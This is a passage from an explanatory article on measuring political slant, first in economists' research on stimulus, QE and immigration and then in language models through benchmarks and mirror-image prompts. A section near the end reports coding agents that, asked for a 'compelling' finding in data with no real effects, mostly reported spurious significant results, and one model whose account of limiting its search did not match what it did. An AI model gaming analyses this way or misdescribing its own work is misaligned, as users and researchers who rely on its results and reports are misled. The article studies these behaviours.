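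The evidence on tax cuts is harder to assign to a side. In *Ten Years After the Financial Crisis*, Ramey (2019) reports that studies using historical documents to find tax changes made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy mostly estimate multipliers between −2 and −3. The minus sign means that output falls when taxes rise. Most standard theoretical models imply effects smaller than 1. Someone could cite the historical studies as evidence that the 2009 tax cuts helped a great deal, or that Congress should have cut tax rates instead of increasing spending. Ramey also reports signs that tax multipliers are smaller in recessions than in expansions, which would make the historical studies weaker evidence of a large effect in 2009.

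Two research organisations read Romer and Bernstein's forecast in opposite ways soon after its release. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Analysis Shows Strong Job Effects from Including Aid for Hard-Pressed Families* treated it as support for aid to poor families and to states. In *Economic Stimulus Pushed by Flawed Jobs Analysis*, Dubay, Campbell and Winfree of the conservative Heritage Foundation objected to the forecast's assumptions and said that more rigorous research favoured cuts in tax rates. This disagreement alone doesn't show that either reading was slanted.

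Surveys show which parts of the question economists dispute. The University of Chicago's business school regularly surveys a panel of economists from leading American departments. In 2012 and again in 2014, most of the panel agreed that the act had made unemployment lower at the end of 2010 than it would otherwise have been, but fewer agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Economists outside the panel disagreed more publicly, and Asatryan and colleagues list a 2009 petition against higher public spending and a 2010 petition in favour of more.

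Researchers disagree about whether the panel's answers follow political lines. Gordon and Dahl (2013) looked for a divide between liberals and conservatives and found none. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) predicted the politics of 39 panel members from the wording of their academic articles, and found that these predictions correlated with the members' answers.

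### Quantitative easing and the inflation of 2021–22

There is a similar dispute to the one over stimulus about *quantitative easing* (QE), in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds. This should lower long-term interest rates and encourage spending. Central banks usually use QE when the economy is in trouble, so a weak economy afterwards may reflect the original trouble, and a recovery might have happened without QE.

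*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) covers 54 studies of the effects of quantitative easing (QE) in the United States, Britain and the euro area. On average, the studies estimated that purchases worth 1% of national output raised output by 0.24% at the peak and prices by 0.19%. The medians were lower, at 0.16% and 0.11%, because a few studies reported very large effects. Most studies found that QE had some effect, so the dispute is mainly about its size.

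American inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, and economists dispute how much prices would have risen under a different policy. One explanation emphasises demand, because Congress passed another stimulus package, worth about $1.9 trillion, in March 2021 while interest rates stayed near zero. Another emphasises supply, because the pandemic had disrupted production and shipping, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices. Inflation also surged in Europe, which had no package of the same size, and this supports the supply explanation, though American inflation was already high before the invasion, which points to demand. Most economists accept that both contributed but disagree about how much.

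### Do economists' readings follow their politics?

Economists' politics should not predict their estimates if those estimates depend only on the evidence. Asatryan and colleagues tested this for the fiscal multiplier. They asked 159 economists who had written multiplier studies how far they agreed with seven statements about economic policy, and 54 replied. For another 22, they inferred a position from petitions, campaign donations and answers to expert surveys. Those who favoured a larger role for government reported multipliers between 0.1 and 0.21 higher, on average, than those who favoured markets.

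In the worked example, a difference of 0.21 would change the estimated output without stimulus by $63 billion, but the two histories are $300 billion apart. On these figures, politics could explain only a modest part of the disagreement. The true share may be larger, because Asatryan and colleagues compared studies of the same type and so would have missed any influence of politics on the choice of model. They also found that significant biases largely disappeared in teams of co-authors from different countries.

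The correlation could have arisen without bias. The studies appeared between 1992 and 2012, but the survey took place in 2019, so economists who kept finding large multipliers might reasonably have come to favour government spending as a result. This objection applies less to the researchers' other measure. Economists from countries with larger governments also reported larger multipliers, and their findings are unlikely to have determined the size of those governments. But countries differ in many other ways that could explain this result, including how they train economists.

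Jelveh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other areas of economics. They trained software on the articles of 2,471 economists who had revealed their politics through donations or petitions. The software then predicted other economists' politics from the phrases they used. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist from outside the training set, it correctly identified which was which about 70% of the time.

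The researchers compared these predictions with published estimates on matters such as the minimum wage and the supply of labour. Economists whom the software placed further right tended to report results that favoured less government intervention. The researchers illustrated the size of the difference with a formula for the best tax rate on top incomes:

top tax rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5 × elasticity)

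The *elasticity* measures how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax. Moving from the most left-wing to the most right-wing authors in this area would raise the estimated elasticity from about 0.20 to 0.44 and lower the recommended top tax rate from 77% to 60%.

Jelveh and colleagues found no correlation between politics and results on topics with no obvious policy stake, such as the value of a recreational area. This makes it less likely that left-wing and right-wing economists report different numbers about everything. But the software predicts an economist's politics from their vocabulary, which their findings might influence. The researchers partly addressed this by using only the first half of each economist's writings, and the correlation they had found on other topics remained. When they measured politics by donations and petitions alone, the correlation was still positive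 but no longer statistically significant, with only 46 papers to analyse. They also could not rule out that economists choose different methods for good reasons that happen to correlate with their politics.

Fabo and colleagues examined a more specific motive in research on QE, where central bankers are judging their employers' policy. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported a peak effect on output that was, on average, about 0.72 percentage points larger than in papers written entirely by academics. The average across all papers was 1.57%. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects also had better careers afterwards. An effect one standard deviation larger was associated with a rise of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior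 economist.

Fabo and colleagues suggest that a central bank may attract economists who already believe its policies work, while sceptics prefer universities. Promotions could also reward influential work, since the five papers with the largest effects on output all appeared in peer-reviewed journals. When the researchers compared estimates within the same paper, central bankers did not seem to favour their own bank's programmes, though few papers covered more than one country. On the other hand, researchers at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders had criticised QE, found smaller effects on output than academics did. Career pressure would produce this pattern, but the statistical evidence for it was weak.

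The gap is also disputed. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, point out that the usual regression method squares each study's distance from the fitted line, which gives a few extreme results a lot of weight. That method puts the gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates of the peak effect on output at 0.164 percentage points, for purchases worth 1% of national output. Two methods that limit the influence of extreme results put it at 0.062 and 0.018, neither statistically significant. The finding that central bankers' papers describe their results more positively held up.

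Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied in another paper titled *Fifty shades of QE*. They argued that the extreme estimates came from credible, widely cited papers, and that a scientist who studies earthquakes should not play down the big ones. They found a positive gap throughout the range of estimates, though it was mostly not significant. Their argument is a good reason to care about the extreme papers, which central bankers have quoted in speeches, but it doesn't show that a typical central bank economist reads the evidence differently from a typical academic.

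People on both sides of this exchange had connections to central banks. Weale and Wieladek disclosed that they had written some of the papers in the sample, and Weale's work was among the studies that often reported the largest effects. Three of the four economists who reported the gap held positions at central banks, which had little to gain from that finding.

In all these cases, the economists could choose their own data. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed an experiment in which 71 teams (158 researchers) used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Their 1,253 statistical models gave results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

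Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the opposite. Five choices, such as whether to count the immigrants already in a country or the number arriving each year, accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Other participants graded each team's methods without knowing its results, and gave the highest marks to teams with moderate views. Borjas and Breznau suggest an innocent explanation, which is that research takes time and people may stop looking once they have a result that makes sense to them. Stopping early would still produce a slant if people with different politics find different results sensible.

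It isn't clear that the pattern exists. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, say that a coding error effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the pattern, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant when those teams are included. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about their comment, reports that they found no significant effect in 81 of the 84 models they tried. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

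Only nine teams opposed immigration, and the raw averages of the two camps were close (0.014 and −0.019). The large difference appeared only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reasonable choices can produce very different answers than that politics drives those choices.

Experiments with reviewers avoid many of these difficulties, because the experimenter controls which conclusion each reviewer sees. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. There were two versions, identical except that the activists had higher well-being than other students in one and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning psychologists gave better ratings to the version in which the activists had higher well-being. In a similar experiment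 in Norway, researchers rated the design of a fictitious study more highly when its conclusion supported left-liberal views.

The experimenters assigned the conclusions at random, so the reviewers' politics could not have come from the study they were rating. Prior beliefs could still justify some of the difference in their ratings, because a surprising result deserves closer scrutiny. But the quality of a study's design does not depend on its results, so this justification is weaker when people are rating the design.

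### Choosing and wording test questions

Researchers can use the same approach with a language model. A *mirror-image pair* is two prompts that are identical except that the favoured side, or the direction of a result, is reversed. For example, both prompts could describe the same study of regional government spending, with a high multiplier in one and a low one in the other. If the model criticises the study's methods more harshly in one version, its criticism depends on the result.

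The two results in the pair should be equally surprising. The published average is 0.85, so a result of 1.5 is more surprising than one of 0.5, even though the two look balanced, and a fair reader might question it more. Results of 0.35 and 1.35 are equally far from the average, but even these may not be equally surprising, because the average depends on the type of spending. The description should therefore specify the type.

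Reversing a famous result could also cause a problem. Language models were probably trained on a great deal of text about the 2009 act, and a model might reject an altered version of a well-known study because it contradicts that text. Invented studies avoid this if their methods and results are believable. The real dispute is still useful when researchers ask a model for its own estimate.

Researchers should also check that the reversal changes which side benefits. A reader of the blog post about Borjas and Breznau objected that the immigration experiment fails this test. Some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to reduce support for social programmes, so a finding that it increases support does not clearly help the pro-immigration side. The fiscal multiplier is a better choice because a higher figure usually strengthens the argument for public spending.

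Each side also needs serious evidence. If nearly all the good studies point one way, a model that agrees with them may be reading them correctly. The size of the 2009 act's effect is therefore a better question than its direction, because most of the surveyed economists agreed that the act lowered unemployment. Asking for a number with a date and a unit also lets researchers measure both the direction and the size of an answer's slant.

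| Draft question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Did the 2009 stimulus work? | "Work" could mean that it had any effect or that it was worth the money | By how many percentage points did the 2009 act change the US unemployment rate at the end of 2010? |
| Did QE help the economy? | Most studies find some effect, so the answer reveals little | How much did bond purchases worth 1% of national output raise output at the peak? |
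| Did government spending cause the inflation of 2021–22? | Most economists accept several causes | How much lower would US inflation have been in 2022 without the March 2021 package? |

A question's vocabulary can also favour a side. Asatryan and colleagues cite research showing that economics journals outside the mainstream often use "austerity", while mainstream journals mostly use "fiscal consolidation". A question about "cuts in government spending" avoids both terms.

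One dispute is not enough, because a high estimate of the 2009 act's benefits could come from either a partisan slant or a general assumption that government spending has powerful effects. The inflation of 2021–22 can help to distinguish the two. Democrats have tended to emphasise the benefits of the 2009 act and play down the 2021 package's contribution to inflation, while Republicans have tended to do the opposite. A general assumption that spending has powerful effects should produce high estimates for both, while a slant towards Democrats should produce a high estimate for 2009 and a low one for 2021. That second combination can also be reasonable, since the economy had more idle workers in 2009 and supply problems pushed up prices in 2021. Researchers would therefore need more disputes in which the partisan and economic explanations predict different answers.

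## Measuring slant on economic questions that have a published answer

Where economists have published an answer, researchers can mark a model's predictions right or wrong and see whether its mistakes favour one side. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 language models in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. They released the study in April and corrected some of its figures in October.

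### Finding the contested questions

The questions come from *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 10,490 cause-and-effect findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers. The researchers began with working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and kept those that later appeared in one of eight leading journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed its findings, each with a treatment (such as a higher minimum wage), an outcome (such as employment) and a sign. The sign is plus for an increase, minus for a decrease, "none" for no statistically significant effect, or "mixed" if the effect varies. The researchers kept findings that appeared in at least two of the three readings, then removed another 27.3% after three other models graded them. Three economics professors checked a sample of the remaining findings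 and approved 86.6%.

Each test question describes a study's setting in a short paragraph, names the treatment and the outcome, and asks for the sign of the effect. It includes none of the study's data or results. The test therefore measures a model's predictions of study findings, which is narrower than measuring how it weighs conflicting studies.

Most findings have no political side. For example, economists of all political views expect a jump in oil prices to raise inflation. To find the exceptions, Lee and colleagues showed each finding, without its sign, to four models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok). They asked each model which sign an economist who favours government intervention would expect, and which sign one who favours free markets would. On the minimum wage, for example, the free-market economist might expect employment to fall, while the interventionist might expect it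 to hold steady or rise.

A finding went forward if at least three of the four models gave the two economists different signs. The researchers then took a majority vote on each economist's sign and called the finding contested if the two signs still differed. This left 1,056 contested findings, or 10.1% of the collection. The published result matched the intervention-oriented expectation in 507 of them, the market-oriented expectation in 371, and neither in 178.

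Two economics professors reviewed the labels of 126 findings. One judged 93.6% of them correct and the other 98.4%. But approving a label is easier than producing one, and the professors might have chosen different signs on their own. The labelling models also saw each paper's title, which can reveal the result. A more serious possibility is that language models oversimplify what market-oriented economists believe. They would then assign that side some predictions that few such economists would make, and studies that happened to confirm those predictions would be unusually hard to guess. Asking economists of both persuasions to predict the signs themselves would be a better check.

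### Two scores

Lee and colleagues calculated two scores for each model:

accuracy gap = accuracy on pro-intervention results − accuracy on pro-market results

directional error score = (errors towards intervention − errors towards the market) ÷ all errors

Suppose a model answers 20 questions, ten with a pro-intervention result and ten with a pro-market one. It gets eight of the first ten right and six of the second ten, so its accuracy gap is 80 − 60 = +20 points. On the two pro-intervention results it gets wrong, it answers once with the sign the market-oriented economist expects and once with "mixed". On the four pro-market results it gets wrong, it answers three times with the sign the intervention-oriented economist expects and once with "none". Its directional error score is (3 − 1) ÷ 6, or +33%.

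### What the 20 models did

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the published result favoured intervention. The average gap was 8.5 points for the 13 closed models, which developers offer only as a service, and 14.2 points for the seven open models, whose weights anyone can download. (In an earlier analysis of 751 questions, the averages were 9.7 and 15.1.) The directional error score was positive for 15 models. It averaged +2.3% for closed models and +7.3% for open ones. The table shows nine of the models, with small mismatches due to rounding.

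| Model | Accuracy, pro-intervention results | Accuracy, pro-market results | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9% |
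| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |

With this many questions, chance could easily move one model's gap by three points, so the three reverse gaps are too small to show that those models favour the market. The gaps above ten points are too large to be due to chance. When the researchers asked 16 of the models the same questions in five other wordings, the average gap stayed between 7 and 10 points for closed models and between 13 and 15 for open ones.

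The newest models in the study tended to have the smallest gaps, but GPT-5.2 had a slightly larger gap than the older and smaller GPT-5 mini (9.7 points). The gap also varied by subject. It was 20.9 points in healthcare and 18.0 in welfare and redistribution, but taxation had a reverse gap of one point.

Two Qwen models were tested before and after *instruction tuning*, the post-training that teaches a base model to follow requests. The accuracy gap grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points in Qwen 3 14B and from 9.9 to 20.3 in Qwen 3 8B. The directional error scores rose more, from −2.0% to +9.6% and from +1.9% to +16.9% respectively. In these two models, the accuracy gap already existed after pre-training, but most of the one-sided errors appeared after instruction tuning. Both models come from one developer, so other model families may differ.

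Pro-market results might simply be harder to predict. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, then compared equal numbers of pro-intervention and pro-market results with the same rating in the same subfield. In the 751-question analysis, this reduced the average gap only from 11.5 to 10.6 points. GPT-5 mini had access to the published sign when it rated each question, and it has a gap itself, so it may have rated pro-market results as harder because they differed from what it would have predicted. Matching on such ratings would hide part of a slant, so this flaw more likely made the gap look too small than too large.

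### Does one example help?

Lee and colleagues also tried showing each model one related finding before the question. If a model underrates pro-market results, a pro-market example might correct that. On questions with a pro-market result, closed models averaged 66.5% after a pro-market example and 66.9% after a pro-intervention one, so the example's politics made almost no difference. They conclude that a single example does not reliably remove the asymmetry.

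That conclusion is less secure than the main result. After a pro-intervention example, closed models were about equally accurate on pro-intervention and pro-market results (67.5% and 66.9%), and after a pro-market example they were slightly more accurate on the pro-market ones. The examples seemed to remove the gap, but only 125 to 158 questions of each kind had a suitable example, so the gap may have been smaller on those questions to begin with. To check, the researchers would need to compare those questions with and without an example.

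Models may also respond to an example's sign more than to its politics. In another EconCausal experiment, Lee and colleagues showed 19 models a finding from one study and asked about a similar effect in another setting. When the two effects had different signs, accuracy was 44.3% with the example and 55.8% without it. A pro-market example with a plus sign could therefore push a model towards plus on a question where the market-oriented economist expects a minus.

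### Guessing the commoner answer

Of the 878 published results that matched one side, 57.7% favoured intervention and 42.3% favoured the market. The models' predictions split similarly, with just over 59% favouring intervention. The accuracy gap may therefore not reflect ideology. A model that had learned these proportions from the economics literature, and relied on them when it had no better basis for a prediction, would do better on pro-intervention results even if it had no political leaning.

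Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions on each side correctly without guessing. For the rest, it guesses either one side's sign or the other's. Its scores then depend on how often it guesses the intervention side's sign.

| Guesses for intervention | Accuracy, pro-intervention results | Accuracy, pro-market results | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 | −15% |
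| 57.7% | 74.6% | 65.4% | +9.2 | 0 |
| 65% | 79.0% | 61.0% | +18.0 | +15% |
| 100% | 100% | 40.0% | +60.0 | +100% |

The model in the second row guesses in proportion to the published record. Its gap of 9.2 points is slightly larger than the closed models' average, although it leans no further than the record does. The directional error score is a better measure here because the model's errors in the two directions cancel out exactly. The model gets a smaller share of the pro-intervention results wrong, but there are more of them.

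GPT-5.2 has a gap of 10.2 points and a directional error score of +0.8%, much like the model in the second row, so its result is weak evidence of a slant. Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3 mini are closer to the third row, which suggests that they lean further towards intervention than the published results do. Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude 4.6 models fall between the first two rows on the directional error score. They look the most even-handed on the accuracy gap, but if 57.7% is the right proportion to guess, they lean slightly towards the market.

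There is some direct evidence that models guess, and that they guess common answers. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and let GPT-4o answer "unknown", it chose that answer on only 6.8% of the economics questions. On the ordinary economics questions, 19 models averaged 80% accuracy when the published sign was plus and 66% when it was minus, but only 18% when it was "none" and 14% when it was "mixed". Plus and minus are by far the most common answers in the collection. Null and mixed results may also be harder to predict from a description of the setting, so guessing may not explain the whole difference.

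Lee and colleagues partly answer the objection with a statistical model that adjusts for the published sign, difficulty, subfield and language model. After these adjustments, the odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher for pro-intervention results, and adjusting for the sign had reduced the estimated advantage by only about a tenth. A simple preference for "plus" is therefore not the main cause. But a language model could have learned a subtler pattern, for example that government programmes usually do what their designers intended. It would then predict a plus for a programme's effect on school attendance and a minus for its effect on poverty, so adjusting for the sign would not remove the advantage for pro-intervention results.

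The differences between models are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar accuracy on pro-intervention results (66.9% and 68.6%) but scored 57.1% and 69.5% on pro-market results. Both presumably learned from much the same economics literature, so any difference in how they guess must come from something else in their training, though that could be a general answering habit rather than a political one.

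### Whether the published record is fair

Guessing in proportion to the published record is reasonable only if that record is a good guide to the truth. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, show that published estimates are biased when some results are more likely to be published than others. They developed corrections and applied them to studies of the minimum wage, among others. A preference for statistically significant results would not by itself favour intervention, but it would if significant results more often supported intervention. Economists also choose what to study, and they can evaluate the programmes that governments adopt, which may be the ones that looked most likely to work.

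Economists' own politics could also matter. Jelveh and colleagues found that economists' predicted politics correlate with the estimates they publish. They also cite California voter registrations in which Democrats outnumbered Republicans among economists by 2.8 to 1. If politics affects results even slightly, this imbalance would tilt the record towards intervention. Nobody knows whether it has done so here, and the true proportion of pro-intervention effects might be above or below 57.7%.

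The test would miss any slant that a model shares with the literature. If published studies overstate the benefits of a policy and a model repeats them, the test marks the model as correct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that selective publication may have skewed their benchmark. They argue that a model less reliable on one side of a dispute is a problem for policy analysis whatever the cause. That is true for users who want to know what a study found, but it doesn't establish that the model reads evidence unfairly.

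### Macroeconomics and newer models

Lee and colleagues compared seven subfields (taxation, healthcare, education, welfare, labour, financial regulation and trade), but not macroeconomics. In EconCausal, 305 test questions carry the macroeconomics code, but the researchers grouped any contested ones under "other", which they left out of the comparison. Even a separate macroeconomics score would be little help in assessing claims about the 2009 stimulus, because the benchmark records only the direction of an effect, so multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 both count as positive.

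Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, came closer to the subject but measured models' policy preferences rather than their estimates of a policy's effects. He asked GPT-4o mini to play a finance minister deciding on a stimulus package and to rate its support from 0 to 100, and he varied the forecasts of the package's consequences. A forecast of high unemployment lowered the rating by 17.5 points, high public debt by 9.0 and high inflation by 5.9, while high growth raised it by only 2.2. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude 3.5 models also responded most to unemployment. These weights partly depend on the size of the changes, since the two growth forecasts were only 1.5 percentage points apart. A model could also give the most weight to unemployment and still estimate the effects of stimulus fairly. Questionnaires on political views have a similar limit, and Barmettler (2026), in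 *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that they did not predict how models would vote in real Swiss referendums.

Two studies had AI agents run their own analyses of whether immigration reduces support for social programmes, the question from Borjas and Breznau's disputed experiment. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents prompted with a pro-immigration persona tended to find positive effects, while those prompted with an anti-immigration persona tended to find negative ones. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), by contrast, two coding agents' estimates barely changed when the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration belief. Both experiments tested a slant the researchers supplied, so neither shows which way the agents lean without one.

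The newest models in Lee and colleagues' comparison, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are now several versions old. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested more recent models in November 2026, but for a different fault. They gave the models simulated data containing no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, when a valid test chosen in advance would do so about 5% of the time. Picking significant results can help either side, so it is not itself a slant, but a model with a slant could use the same freedom to favour one side. A model's account of its own restraint may also be unreliable. When GPT-6-Luna analysed the immigration data, it explicitly tried to limit its search for results, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its final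 analysis again when that analysis gave a significant result.

Repeating Lee and colleagues' test on current models would be straightforward, since the EconCausal questions are public. Memory could complicate the results, because a model that remembers a paper's result does not have to guess it and so cannot reveal a slant. Lee and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only the text of the questions, named the title, an author and the journal for 78% of a sample of 68 source papers. In that sample, however, models that recognised a paper were not reliably better at predicting its result.

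None of these researchers asked the models to predict their own scores, so the results cannot show whether any model recognises its slant. Lee and colleagues' questions would suit such a test because the correct self-description differs between models. Qwen 3 8B is about 20 points more accurate when the evidence favours intervention, but the results don't support that description of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models would give the same answer if they merely repeated the common finding that language models lean left.

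## Measuring slant when no answer is agreed

Lee and colleagues could mark a model's predictions right or wrong because each question had a published result. Nobody can do that for an estimate of how much the 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment. Researchers can still check whether a model applies the same standards to both sides, because that check doesn't depend on which side is right.

### Reversing a study's result

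The best-known experiment of this kind used human readers. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 48 undergraduates two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For each student, one study found a deterrent effect and the other found the opposite. The researchers swapped the results for half of the students, so each method supported deterrence for some readers and undermined it for others.

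Supporters and opponents both rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. The quality of the methods can't explain this, because each method appeared with both results. Students on both sides also said the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views.

Later researchers confirmed the uneven ratings more readily than the strengthening of views. Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked students to report how their own opinions had changed, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* that the effect depended on such self-reports. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found that people generally moved towards the evidence they read, even when it contradicted their views.

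Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that a well-founded prior belief can justify some of the unevenness. They thought the students went wrong by treating the evidence they had discounted as new support for the belief that had led them to discount it.

Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) adapted a related test for eight language models in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. They told the models to answer as people with particular identities and interpret invented figures on gun control and crime. Models given a political identity were up to 90% more likely to read the figures correctly when the right answer suited that identity. As in the immigration experiments with personas, the researchers introduced the slant through their instructions.

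### How much doubt a prior belief justifies

Researchers who find uneven ratings need to know how much of the unevenness a fair reader would also show. Bayes' rule, which gives the change of belief that a piece of evidence justifies, provides an answer. In odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80%.

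Suppose a model gives an 80% probability to the claim that the fiscal multiplier for some kind of spending is above 1. It then reads a new study which, judging by the method alone, has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study puts the multiplier on the correct side of 1 nine times out of ten, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. The chance of a high result is therefore

- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if the claim is true
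- 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 if the claim is false

A high result has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6. It raises the odds from 4 to about 18, which is a probability of 95%. A low result has a ratio of 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22, and lowers the odds to about 0.88, a probability of 47%.

The reader should also revise its opinion of the study, because an unsound study is more likely than a sound one to produce a surprising result. The same figures give the following probabilities that the study is sound.

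| Starting belief that the multiplier is above 1 | Study is sound, after a high result | Study is sound, after a low result | Justified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 80% | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
| 95% | 87% | 53% | 34 points |

An undecided reader has no reason to rate the study differently when its result changes. A reader who starts at 80% can justify a gap of 18 points between the two ratings. If a model reports a starting belief of 80% and its ratings differ by 30 points, that belief doesn't explain the other 12 points, which are evidence of slant. Researchers using this method must ask for the model's starting belief before showing it the study.

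The calculation also makes Lord, Ross and Lepper's complaint precise. A fair reader who sees one high result and one low result from equally good studies multiplies the odds by 4.6 and then by 0.22. These cancel out, so a belief that started at 80% stays at 80%. A reader who keeps the high result but rejects the low one as unsound ends at 95%, even though the two results together favour neither side.

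This test can't detect a bad starting belief. A model that begins 95% sure of a high multiplier may pass by weighing every new study consistently with that belief. Yet the average published multiplier is 0.85, so such confidence would be hard to defend for government spending in general. The model may have acquired the belief through a slant in its training. Deciding whether a starting belief is reasonable means weighing the disputed evidence again, which the consistency test was meant to avoid.

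### Mirror-image prompts

AI developers mostly test for political slant with prompts that take opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. One pair covers Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence and telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers to each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

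On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic ran the Claude, Grok and Llama models with their system prompts, which are standing instructions from the developer, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic also found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness.

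Newer models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for the earlier Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. The improvement came on requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, so it reveals little about how the model weighs evidence.

*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's 5.5 models scored 99% for even-handedness in October. The site also ran its own 36 mirror-prompt pairs on two of those models, and a judge from another company passed between 34 and 36 of them. That test is too small to confirm a score of 99%, since a model that is even-handed only 92% of the time would still pass all 36 pairs about once in 20 attempts.

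A high score does not rule out slant. The score counts uneven pairs but not their direction, so the few that remain could all favour the same side. A model can also write equally good essays for both sides and still give a slanted estimate when asked what the evidence shows. Equal treatment may itself be wrong when the evidence favours one side. Most of the economists in the Chicago survey agreed that the 2009 act lowered unemployment, so a model asked to argue that it raised unemployment should have less evidence to offer. A grader that expects equally strong evidence would mark an accurate model down.

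*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) recorded the direction of slant in 12,318 pairs of texts by 11 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In each pair, one text argued for something and the other against it. The grader judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven, and the text in favour came out ahead 11.5 times as often as the text against.

Part of that imbalance may come from a general habit of supporting things more readily than opposing them, because the side in favour was not always the left-wing one. On military policy, for example, the texts in favour supported defence operations. But the imbalance was greatest on gender, immigration and climate change, the three topics where all 11 models did worst. There, the texts in favour supported gender policies, migration and environmental policies, which are usually left-leaning positions in American politics.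 We can't tell from the grades whether the models had less good material for the opposing texts or simply made less effort.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The two older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst, and the GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors'.

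Charged liberal prompts pulled the answers away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This doesn't establish a slant, because the prompts differ in subject as well as political side, and either difference could affect the answers. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt mentions children dying while they seek asylum, and the charged conservative one asks why the military isn't securing the border.

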